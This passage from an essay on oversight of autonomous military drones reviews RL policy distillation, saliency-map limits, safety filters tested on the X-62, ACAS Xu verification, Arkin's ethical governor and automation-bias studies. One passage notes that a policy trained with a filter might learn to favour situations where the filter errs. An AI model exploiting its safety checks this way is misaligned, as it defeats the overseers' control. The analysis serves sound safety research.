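Engineers can also copy the network into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe the procedure:

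1. Let the network control the system, and record each situation and the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree take control, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, fit another tree, and repeat.

A tree that makes a small mistake can soon reach situations that the network never reached. That is probably why the trees in the study did worse when the researchers stopped after the second step.

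### Whether the explanation matches the network

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. RL agents are famous for opening a tunnel through the wall and sending the ball up it. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which seems to confirm that the agent has learned to aim there.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by changing the game. In one version they mirrored the wall, which put the tunnel on the other side, and in another they also mirrored the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel, but the pattern did not carry over in either version. They also collected 46 claims about RL agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence.

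Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test. If a drone's map highlights a man's rifle, for instance, testers could move the rifle, remove it, or replace it with a shovel, and see whether the drone's decision changes. This is good advice for a reviewer or an investigator, but it requires realistic altered scenes, and an operator in the middle of an attack cannot follow it.

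Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced a model's output, not how the model used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence that the picture shows a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence that it shows a flute, yet they look essentially the same. Likewise, the map for a drone that mistook a shovel for a rifle might highlight the same part of the image as the map for a drone that correctly recognised a rifle.

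### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand directly. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has little reason to trust the explanation or the model.

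An explanatory model can closely match another model's predictions and still explain them incorrectly. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in American data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race. An explanation based on the second model would cite race as the reason for a defendant's prediction, although the original model never used it.

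Rudin also claims that readable models often perform as well as black boxes. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 factors, to predict reoffending. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would only require developers to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

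The argument about faithfulness is strong against saliency maps and trees that merely imitate a network, but weaker against reward bars, which are part of the calculation that selects the action. The claim about performance rests mainly on data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, which make up much of a drone's input, but argues that engineers can build some readability into image models too.

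Rudin also answers worries about manipulation by arguing that a well-designed credit score can be public, because people raise it by becoming more creditworthy. This argument transfers poorly to war, where an enemy who learned a drone's rules could use them to disguise tanks or make civilian lorries look like targets. Reviewers could still read the rules in confidence, and opacity gives limited protection, since the program that beat KataGo never had access to its weights. Rudin's weaker proposal seems well suited to weapons, because it would replace a general argument about readability with a measured difference in performance between readable and opaque policies for the particular drone.

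### What readable policies lose

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 endings, or leaves, and compared their scores on standard simulated control tasks. These are some of their results:

| Task | Network | Tree | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 | −2% |
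| Swimmer: swim forward | 355 | 355 | None |
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft | 149 | 233 | +56% |
| HalfCheetah: run on two legs | 8,898 | 5,023 | −44% |
| Walker2d: walk on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 | −54% |

The trees lost little or no score on the simpler tasks, and the LunarLander tree outscored the network, possibly because the network had fitted its training too closely. The trees lost about half the score on the two hardest tasks, where the policy has to coordinate six joints continuously. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on the number of leaves caused this loss.

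If a decision tree with 1,024 leaves is balanced, an investigator could easily trace any one decision through ten questions, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but a reviewer who wanted to know everything the tree might do would have to check all 1,024 leaves. Saldiran and colleagues object to simplified policies for this reason. They argue that a tree deep enough to match the network becomes too large to be an improvement.

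Pruning helps on some tasks. Ringer and Tokic cut a CartPole tree to six leaves without losing performance. On a version of LunarLander with finer controls, the full tree earned 90% of the network's score and a tree with 32 leaves earned 78%. They measured readability by counting leaves and did not test the trees with human readers.

Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 small policies, including trees, simple equations and small networks. These nearly always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. Some fairly readable policies reached the pass mark on Pong, which has 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, which has 17, but none did on Seaquest, which has 180. A policy can also pass despite a large loss in performance, since the pass mark for HalfCheetah was 3,000 points, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network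 scored.

The Atari policies also worked from a list of objects that another program had extracted from the screen. A drone would probably have to rely on an opaque recognition network for that step.

Flying an aircraft at its limits probably resembles the harder tasks, so a readable flight policy might perform much worse than a learned one. The decision to attack may be different, because it is a choice between a few actions and the law bases it on things people can name, such as whether the target is military and whether civilians are nearby. If a drone had reliable information about those things, a readable rule might perform almost as well as a learned one. Rudin's argument would then be strongest for the decision to kill, which also most needs an explanation. But this is conjecture, because none of these benchmarks includes such a decision.

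### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Saulières found that only 55 of 238 works on explaining RL included a user study. Anderson and colleagues ran one of the more informative user studies, in which 124 people who had never studied AI watched an RL agent play a simple war game with tanks and forts. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. Each participant saw reward bars, saliency maps, both, or neither.

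People who saw both explanations described the agent's method significantly better at the end than people who saw neither, but no group got better at predicting its actions over time. On three of the decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. Some found the amount of information confusing. Although most decisions allowed eight minutes, participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

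The agent also had a hidden flaw left over from training, when it had sometimes attacked at random. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a fault that is hard to see in an agent's behaviour, although most people who saw the bars missed it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* (2023) also reports significant benefits from reward bars in two user studies. A reviewer with plenty of time has reason to want the bars, but they may help an operator less, since Saldiran and colleagues note that people find them harder to interpret alongside moving video than with still images.

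Understanding a system is also different from knowing when to overrule it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With written explanations, people accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, up from 69.9% without them. But they overrode only about 38% to 40% of the wrong advice, with or without explanations.

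In 100 such decisions, 25 pieces of advice would be wrong, and people would follow about 15 of them with or without explanations. The explanations would improve the overall result because people would accept three or four more of the 75 correct pieces of advice. Explanations with this effect are useful when buying cars, but they are poorly suited to an operator whose main purpose is to stop wrongful attacks. Trained operators might do better than these participants, but they would also be under far more pressure.

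In the same experiment, some participants saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. They followed the advice more when the two agreed, even though the researchers had designed the experiment so that agreement had no bearing on accuracy. Seeing a conflict between the assessments did not change participants' decisions. A drone operator might likewise treat a match between camera and radar as proof, and fail to act on a mismatch.

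Other studies suggest that explanations can raise trust more than they should. In a medical study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants gave an AI with explanations an average trust score of 8.8, compared with 7.3 for a black box and 8.4 for their own manual work. At least one participant performed poorly while trusting the system. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that text explanations misled people into adopting a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time if they had no AI experience and 36.9% of the time if they did. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often, at 59.0%, so experience with AI did not reliably protect people.

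According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. This would add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own evidence. The paper recommends making users answer questions such as why the AI might be wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that such measures reduce overreliance but require more effort, and an operator may not have time for that.

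### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is probably the closest civilian case, because controllers must judge quickly whether a decision about moving aircraft is sound, and mistakes can kill. Mehmeti and colleagues did not test their explanations on controllers. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed British controllers two agents working in a simulated sector, but neither agent had learned by RL. Hawk followed rules, while Falcon calculated the best plans for many aircraft together. The display marked the aircraft that had influenced each decision and showed the routes Falcon had planned.

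The controllers used the display to find mistakes. For example, they saw that Hawk had treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots. Falcon's complete plans were useful but harder to interpret. These findings are preliminary and come from controllers thinking aloud, so they do not establish how many errors the display would help people catch.

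The controllers could recognise Hawk's mistake because the display used a concept from their own work, and they already knew which closing speeds matter. A drone's display could help its operator recognise mistakes in the same way if it listed the evidence that a target was military in terms the operator could check. This would be much harder with a policy that turned raw images directly into a command to attack.

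More detail would not necessarily help. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another air traffic agent, with a timeline that lets controllers replay each conflict and see which strategy the agent chose. Its developers intend the timeline for training and later review, because they think so much detail would burden controllers unnecessarily during routine work. A drone's reviewers and investigators could use a similar tool, but the drone's operator would have much less detail when deciding whether to stop an attack.

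## Whether hard limits can make an opaque policy safe

Engineers can restrict what a learned policy does even if they cannot explain it. They put a much simpler program, called a safety filter, between the policy and the aircraft. The filter checks each command and overrides any that would break a stated limit, such as a minimum altitude. Fighter aircraft already carry similar systems. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic systems that predict when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, then roll its wings level and pull it up, whatever the pilot is doing.

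A filter can check a command without information about why the policy issued it, so it works equally well on readable and opaque policies. But the limit must be written as a quantity the drone can measure, such as altitude, so a filter cannot enforce a limit that depends on whether a person is a civilian.

### How a safety filter works

Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that every command must meet. In its simplest form it is

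dh/dt ≥ −kh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive constant. So h may fall, but no faster than k times its current value. If h starts at h₀ and the condition always holds, h is at least h₀e^(−kt) after t seconds, which gets closer and closer to zero but never reaches it.

The filter passes on the policy's command, u₀, if it meets the condition. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does, which is the u that minimises (u − u₀)².

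Suppose a filter limits a drone's descent speed to kh, where h is its height above an altitude floor and k is 0.5 per second. At 100 m the limit is 50 m/s, so a command to descend at 30 m/s goes through unchanged. At 20 m the filter cuts the same command to 10 m/s, and at 2 m to 1 m/s. The drone will not reach the floor even if the policy keeps commanding 30 m/s.

This example assumes that the drone can change its rate of descent instantly, which no aircraft can. Suppose it can accelerate upwards at no more than 20 m/s². If it is descending at 30 m/s, it needs 30²/(2 × 20) = 22.5 m to stop, so if it is only 20 m above the floor, it will go through the floor whatever the filter does. A filter with k = 0.5, running from the start, would have begun to slow the descent at 60 m, where the limit is 30 m/s, and would have needed an upward acceleration of only 15 m/s². With k = 2, it would have waited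 until 15 m and then needed 60 m/s². A larger k therefore lets the filter intervene later but requires a greater upward acceleration when it does.

The hard part of designing a filter is finding a smaller set of states from which the aircraft can still recover. Molnar and colleagues warn that a filter loses its mathematical guarantee if it handles the aircraft's physical limits by simply cutting off commands the aircraft cannot carry out, or by relaxing the safety condition when no command satisfies it.

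### The Guardrails flights

Singletary and colleagues built a filter called Guardrails that deals with this by predicting a recovery. It repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees, and takes h to be the smallest margin on the predicted path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

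The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 at the limit. Suppose λ is 0.75, the pilot wants to roll left at 40 degrees per second, and the backup manoeuvre calls for 20 degrees per second to the right. The aircraft then rolls right at 5 degrees per second. Guardrails needs less computation than the filter above and takes over gradually, but it doesn't search for the smallest change as that filter does.

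The team tested the control barrier function on the X-62, the modified F-16 from the air-combat trials, completing 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The limits covered g-force (between 0.2 and 4 g), altitude (a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet in one test) and a geofence, a boundary around restricted airspace. Some tests combined all three.

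The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the restricted airspace while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the boundary. In another, the pilot repeatedly challenged several limits at once for ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits, but it exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because the filter's model simplified how the real aircraft responded to commands.

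That model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and sets the angle between the wings and the oncoming air to zero. Fourteen successes alone would leave a failure rate of almost one in five plausible, by the calculation applied earlier to the 27 intercepts. But the case for Guardrails rests on a theorem that covers every command the pilot could give, provided that the aircraft behaves like the model. The flights are evidence that it mostly does, although it didn't during the small g violations. The team could have prevented them with a wider margin or a better model.

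Guardrails also enforced only the limits its designers had listed. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding further limits to prevent this. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth, and the filter intervened earlier than necessary. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, but the paper reports these faults openly.

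A human pilot supplied all the commands in these tests, although the X-62 can fly under AI control. In one way, a pilot trying to break a limit tests the filter harder than a policy that merely makes mistakes. However, the theorem assumes that a small change in the aircraft's state produces only a small change in the command, and a policy that jumps between a few fixed manoeuvres may not satisfy this. A filter can also push a policy into situations it never met in training, such as flying along a boundary for minutes at a time. The policy might then do everything else worse, even though the aircraft would stay inside the boundary.

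Molnar and colleagues put a filter on an RL policy in a simulation of the X-62 based on flight-test data. The policy had learned to hold a set altitude, heading and speed. When its course led towards another aircraft, the filter changed its commands and steered it clear, even though the filter used a much cruder model than the simulation did. This was only one encounter, and a policy trained to fight would probably test the filter much harder than one trained to fly straight. The simulation also stopped if the aircraft broke other limits, such as those on g-force. The team tuned the filter to keep the aircraft within those limits, but nothing guaranteed that it would stay within them.

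The choice of h matters too. One version the team tried in a simpler simulation could avoid other aircraft but might fail at a geofence, because it never used rolling to turn. Two other versions handled both tasks.

### Proving what a small network will do

A filter limits the policy from outside. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that the network itself has a given property for every input in a specified range, including inputs no one has tested.

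Much of this research uses ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers first computed a table of the best advice for each situation, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes. In a prototype, they replaced it with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. The networks learned by imitating the table instead of by trial and reward, but they turn a situation into an action, as an RL policy does.

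*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for checking these networks. Each network has 300 nodes, and each node outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger. Once the computer fixes which nodes output zero, the rest of the calculation is linear and can be solved exactly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a 91-digit number, which is too many to check one at a time. Reluplex instead searches for an input that violates the stated property, and tries both possibilities for a node only when it has to. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

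The team checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. They proved on 42 networks that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property on 41 networks but ran out of time on four, and that check took about four and a half days of computing. A check of a third property never finished, and a check of a fourth found an input for which a network's advice differed from the table's. The developers planned to correct this defect by retraining. Testing 1.5 million simulated encounters could not have proved that no such input existed.

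Verification tools have improved since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition now allows each tool about two minutes per ACAS Xu property. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million.

However, the claims people try to prove about large networks are much narrower. Those about the image classifier cover whether changing some or all of the pixels in a single photograph could change its label. Another set of checks covers indoor scenes and camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof could show that slightly different lighting would not make the network label a particular lorry as a tank, but it could not show that the network recognises lorries, because nobody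 can write down which of all possible images show one. Proofs that cover every state a system can be in are available mainly for small control tasks. One set in the competition involves two to six measurements and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

A statement about a network can also be true without ensuring safety. Even if the network always commands a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead, the turn may come too late. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore checked the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant responses to commands and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They then worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether any could follow from an encounter that began with the aircraft more than ten nautical miles apart.

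They usually found one in less than a minute. In the most worrying case, the protected aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft approaching from behind, but the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version that rounded its inputs, and only under restricted conditions, such as when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found a near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, below that range.

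Some of these cases are hard to find by random testing. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, Bak and Tran found about one near-collision per 21 million random simulations, so a test of 1.5 million would usually have found none.

Rounding the inputs is a promising way to check an opaque policy. It reduces the possible inputs to a finite list, so engineers only have to run the network on each entry, and the network's size hardly matters. This is practical for a controller that receives a handful of numbers, as the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu does, but not for one that receives camera images, which have far too many possible values.

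### Which limits on force software can enforce

A limit on attacks is in one respect easier to enforce than a limit on flight, because a drone that has not yet released its weapon can nearly always hold its fire, while an aircraft close to the ground needs room to recover. Engineers can enforce a deadline or a maximum number of attacks with a simple check before release, without a barrier function. But a filter can't moderate an attack the way it can slow a descent from 30 m/s to 10 m/s. It has to either allow the attack or block it, and it may be unable to undo one that it has allowed.

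| Limit | What the software measures | What could make it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay inside an area | Distance to the boundary | Jammed or falsified satellite signals |
| Stay above an altitude | Height above the floor | A faulty altimeter |
| Stop at a deadline | Time remaining | A faulty clock |
| Make at most two attacks | Attacks made so far | A fault in the counter |
| Keep away from hospitals | Distance to the nearest one on the map | A hospital missing from the map |
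| Never attack a civilian | A classifier's score | Anything that misleads the classifier |

Engineers can often allow for errors in area, altitude and time. If the drone's estimate of its position is rarely wrong by more than 50 m, they can move the boundary in by 50 m. A second navigation method may reveal that someone is falsifying the satellite signal. Requiring a higher score from the classifier does not give the same protection, because a classifier can be completely confident and wrong. No sensor measures civilian status directly, so there is nothing to check the score against during the attack.

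Suppose a filter blocks any attack when the classifier estimates more than a 1% chance that the target is a civilian. Engineers could define h = 0.01 − c, where c is the classifier's estimate, and prove that the drone never attacks when h is negative. The proof would be correct, but it would cover only the estimate, so the drone could still kill a civilian if the classifier wrongly put c at or below 0.01.

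Such a filter helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the policy. Suppose the policy mistakes civilians for fighters in 100 encounters and tries to attack them. If the filter has its own classifier, which misidentifies 2% of civilians as fighters and whose errors are unrelated to the policy's, about two of the attacks go ahead. If the filter uses the same recognition network as the policy, all 100 may go ahead, because the same error affects both. Real classifiers probably fall somewhere between these cases, but two networks trained on similar images and using the same camera are likely to share many errors. If engineers trained the policy with the filter in place, the policy might also learn to favor situations in which the filter is wrong, because its attacks go through in those situations.

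The measurable limits are still valuable because they cap the damage each drone can do. With a maximum of two attacks, a drone whose policy always chose the wrong target would strike only two wrong targets. But a thousand such drones could strike two thousand, and the cap has no effect on whether any particular attack is justified.

Area and time limits can do more when people have already judged whether civilians are present. A commander might establish at noon that a stretch of open sea contains only enemy warships, and confine the drone to it until half past twelve. The filter can enforce both limits well without having to recognise civilians, because people have already established that none are there. The deadline is needed because that knowledge goes out of date. This method suits the nearly empty places where Simpson and Müller thought autonomous weapons most defensible. It works badly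 in a town, because drawing a boundary around a street doesn't keep civilians out.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is the best-known attempt to put the laws of war into a filter. He proposed it as a way for machines to fight more lawfully than soldiers. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits it as the first working example of a machine that reasons explicitly about ethics. The governor is a separate module that intercepts any proposed action involving lethal force. It assembles evidence as statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with a list of prohibitions and obligations. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation requires the attack. Otherwise, it looks for a way to carry out the attack with less harm to bystanders and buildings.

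Arkin's team tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a way to attack that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

These results are good evidence that software can apply written rules consistently. The governor can also record which rule blocked an attack, which is more than most filters do. When it allows an attack, the record shows that no prohibition applied, but not why the policy selected the attack.

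The scenarios did not test whether the governor's evidence would be true. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* points out that Arkin's team assumed a machine could identify targets accurately "despite the fog of war" and supplied the relevant information as part of each scenario. In the funeral scenario, for example, the governor's input included the fact that the people present were soldiers. Arkin stated the assumption openly and gave reasons for expecting technology to meet it, but identifying targets accurately is the hardest part of the problem.

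*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that a robot classifies people correctly when unarmed soldiers may be entitled to protection as prisoners and civilians who take part in the fighting may lose theirs. Both cases depend more on what people are doing, and sometimes what they intend, than on what they look like. A man carrying a rifle might be a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep, so better cameras alone would not be enough to classify him correctly.

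Proportionality is harder still. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportionate. Arkin's prototype calculated what it called proportionality by rating the military importance of a target from 1 to 5 and looking up how much collateral damage each rating allowed. But the team had invented the values for the demonstration, so the prototype applied a general judgement that people had already made, without weighing the particular people in the taxi against the particular convoy. A policy's reward function has the same weakness, though a table is easier to read and dispute.

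Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, worries instead that a governor with a limited list of rules might block many legitimate attacks and leave the weapon useless, because war produces more situations than anyone can write rules for. This would be a drawback in battle, but a wrongly blocked attack is usually easier to put right than a wrongly allowed one. Musandu would let a weapon use what it had learned without supervision to restrain or inspect its attacks, but not to start them. The distinction is sensible, although a learned restraint would bring back some of the opacity the governor was meant to avoid.

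It is unclear whether any military will use the design. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a finished project to the US Defense Department and get little or no feedback.

The governor would be more reliable if it used only facts that software can check, such as whether an operator has approved the attack. A filter could block every weapon release that lacked a recent approval, and engineers could prove that it would do so whatever the policy did. A misidentified civilian would then be in danger only if the operator also missed the mistake, so the civilian's safety would depend largely on how well operators notice such mistakes in the time they have.

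## How people perform when they supervise lethal machines

Psychologists have tested how readily people reject a machine's wrong advice, but mostly on students, members of the public and cadets doing simplified tasks. The best evidence about trained crews in combat is older and comes from an air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Changing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a robot advised people on simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether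 to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants did not know that it disagreed with them at random in half of the rounds.

In the laboratory, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed, and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the online version, 423 participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of the time for an animated humanoid and 65.1% for a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text.

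These reversals were more reasonable than they look. When two observers disagree about a two-way choice, it is best to follow the one who is right more often, provided their mistakes are independent and neither answer was more likely beforehand. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and they could not look at the symbol again. In the laboratory, participants who switched to the robot's answer had been 49% confident in their first answer on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people defer to a machine when they are unsure and cannot check, but they do not show that people ignore evidence in front of them. An operator studying a blurred figure on a screen may well be unsure and unable to check.

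Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they deferred to the machine somewhat less when doing so meant killing. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police.

### From the public to cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task somewhat closer to military work. They taught 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst,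 and could change their answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among people advised by the AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small, and changing an answer was often the right thing to do. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5.

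Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public, arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. Later results cast doubt on that. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were about the same age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

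The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The matched public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging for any system that depends on commanders reading a test report. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the cadets better. The cadets had already scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and West Point selects its students as well as training them.

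They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. If 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there were about 519 trials with advice, and the analysis covers 516. Rejecting correct advice that often would be a serious problem. In 1988, by their account, the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and the crew overrode it and shot the airliner down.

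The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine has not prompted them. Omission is the most important error for an operator who has only a veto.

An adviser can also shift cadets' values. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a field study in which 62 US military cadets spent three months working in a simulated command centre with either a robot adviser or a human one. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' on a five-point scale. When the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 moved towards that option, including 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human. When the adviser recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 moved again.

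No group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers kept asking. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an operator's approval always reflects a settled view about how many civilian deaths an attack could justify.

Samples like these can show that people defer to machines and which conditions make them defer more, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained operator would approve a wrongful attack. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who judged matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies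 in which experts did a task from their own job found much weaker bias or none. A percentage from an online sample would therefore probably overstate the problem for soldiers. However, nobody in these experiments was exhausted, under fire, or months into approving requests that had nearly all been correct, and those conditions could make soldiers defer more.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The crews of the US Army's Patriot system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were experts doing their own job, with their own lives at stake. Patriot detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. It did not use a learned policy, so the case is evidence about the people rather than about RL. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the system to fire.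 In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

Crews could not see what they were shooting at. The control station showed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, and the system sent coded signals that friendly aircraft were supposed to answer. An aircraft the software had misclassified would have looked to the crew much like a real missile. According to slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), an officer was responsible for identifying the object and deciding whether to engage, and an assistant was responsible for firing.

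At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot air-defence system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were its target. They fired at the jet and killed the two airmen aboard. The US Army general who later asked for a study of the problem described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

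The inquiries disagreed on what to blame. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the coded signal, and found that the crew had followed procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Register (2004) reports that a British minister also cited the identification system, but added that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them. An Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers' skill at tracking everything else in the air had deteriorated.

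After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a chance to check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias.

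The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the wider system and found that the identification signals had performed very poorly, as they had in earlier exercises. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with little information from other radars. The crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq they faced nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights.

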